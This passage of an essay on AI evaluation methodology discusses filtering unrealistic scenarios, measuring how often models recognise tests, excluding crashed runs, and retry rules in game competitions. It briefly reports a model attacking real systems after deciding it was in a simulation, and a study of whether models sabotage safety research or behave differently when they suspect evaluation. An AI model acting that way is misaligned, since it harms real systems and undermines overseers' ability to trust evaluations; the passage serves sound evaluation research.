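A realism filter is less precise because it removes or rewrites whole scenarios that look artificial. It does the least harm when applied before the run starts, because a reviewer or classifier that sees only the scenario's text cannot base its decision on what the target later does. The remaining scenarios may still be unrepresentative. Extreme situations tend to look artificial, so a filter could leave mostly believable office work, with few opportunities for the target to do anything dangerous.

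Filtering finished runs is riskier, particularly if the filter removes runs in which the target says it is in a simulation. An agent that treats being tested as permission to misbehave is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test. Such a filter would have removed Anthropic's Mythos 5 run, in which the model decided that everything was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

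It seems better to measure how often models recognise a test than to exclude the runs in which they do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They also analysed how readily and how well the models could tell evaluations from real use. With both kinds of data, evaluators can report how often a model misbehaves in runs where it voices suspicion and in runs where it does not. A large gap would suggest that the overall rate may be misleading, though a model may also suspect a test without saying so.

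### Crashes, head starts and retries

Some runs are excluded for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11, with a twelfth run excluded because an infrastructure problem cut it short.

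Readers can check how much this exclusion matters only because AISI disclosed the interrupted run. If that run would have failed, GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls from 100 to 92 per cent, and the lower bound of its 95 per cent confidence interval falls from about 76 to 66 per cent. The model still usually succeeds, and the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol remains.

Even crashes unrelated to an agent's actions may affect some agents more than others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If servers fail at a steady rate, the slower model is almost three times as likely to be interrupted. Its longest runs are the most likely to be interrupted, and those may also be the ones in which it is struggling, so excluding every interrupted run could make a slow agent look better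 than it is. A single interruption is far too little evidence to show that this happened here, but organisers of longer series should check how far each run had got when it stopped.

AISI also found that a configuration error had given the models more access to the internal network than intended. Because excluding the affected runs would have left nothing to report, AISI published the results and described the error. These results are still good evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside the network, but weaker evidence of whether they could have got in. AISI plans to run future tests from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

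When a misconfiguration affects a result that is easy to measure again, evaluators can correct the number. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and recorded the revision in a dated change log.

Illegal moves are a more frequent problem in competitions where language models play board or card games against each other. Organisers can count an illegal move as a loss or let the model try again. A retry is a very small rewind, and the choice of rule can decide the ranking. Suppose a model proposes an illegal move 2 per cent of the time, makes 40 moves per game, and wins 60 per cent of the games it finishes. If one illegal move loses the game, the model forfeits 55 per cent of its games and wins only 27 per cent. With one retry per move, it forfeits less than 2 per cent and wins 59 per cent.

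The second figure assumes that retries are independent. A model that has lost track of its pieces may propose the same illegal move again, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

Both the strict and the lenient rule are unbiased if the organisers set them in advance and apply them to everyone. The strict rule measures a model's skill together with its knowledge of the game's rules, while the lenient one, which allows retries, comes closer to measuring skill alone. A win rate under the lenient rule doesn't show how many retries a model needed, so organisers should publish that number beside it.
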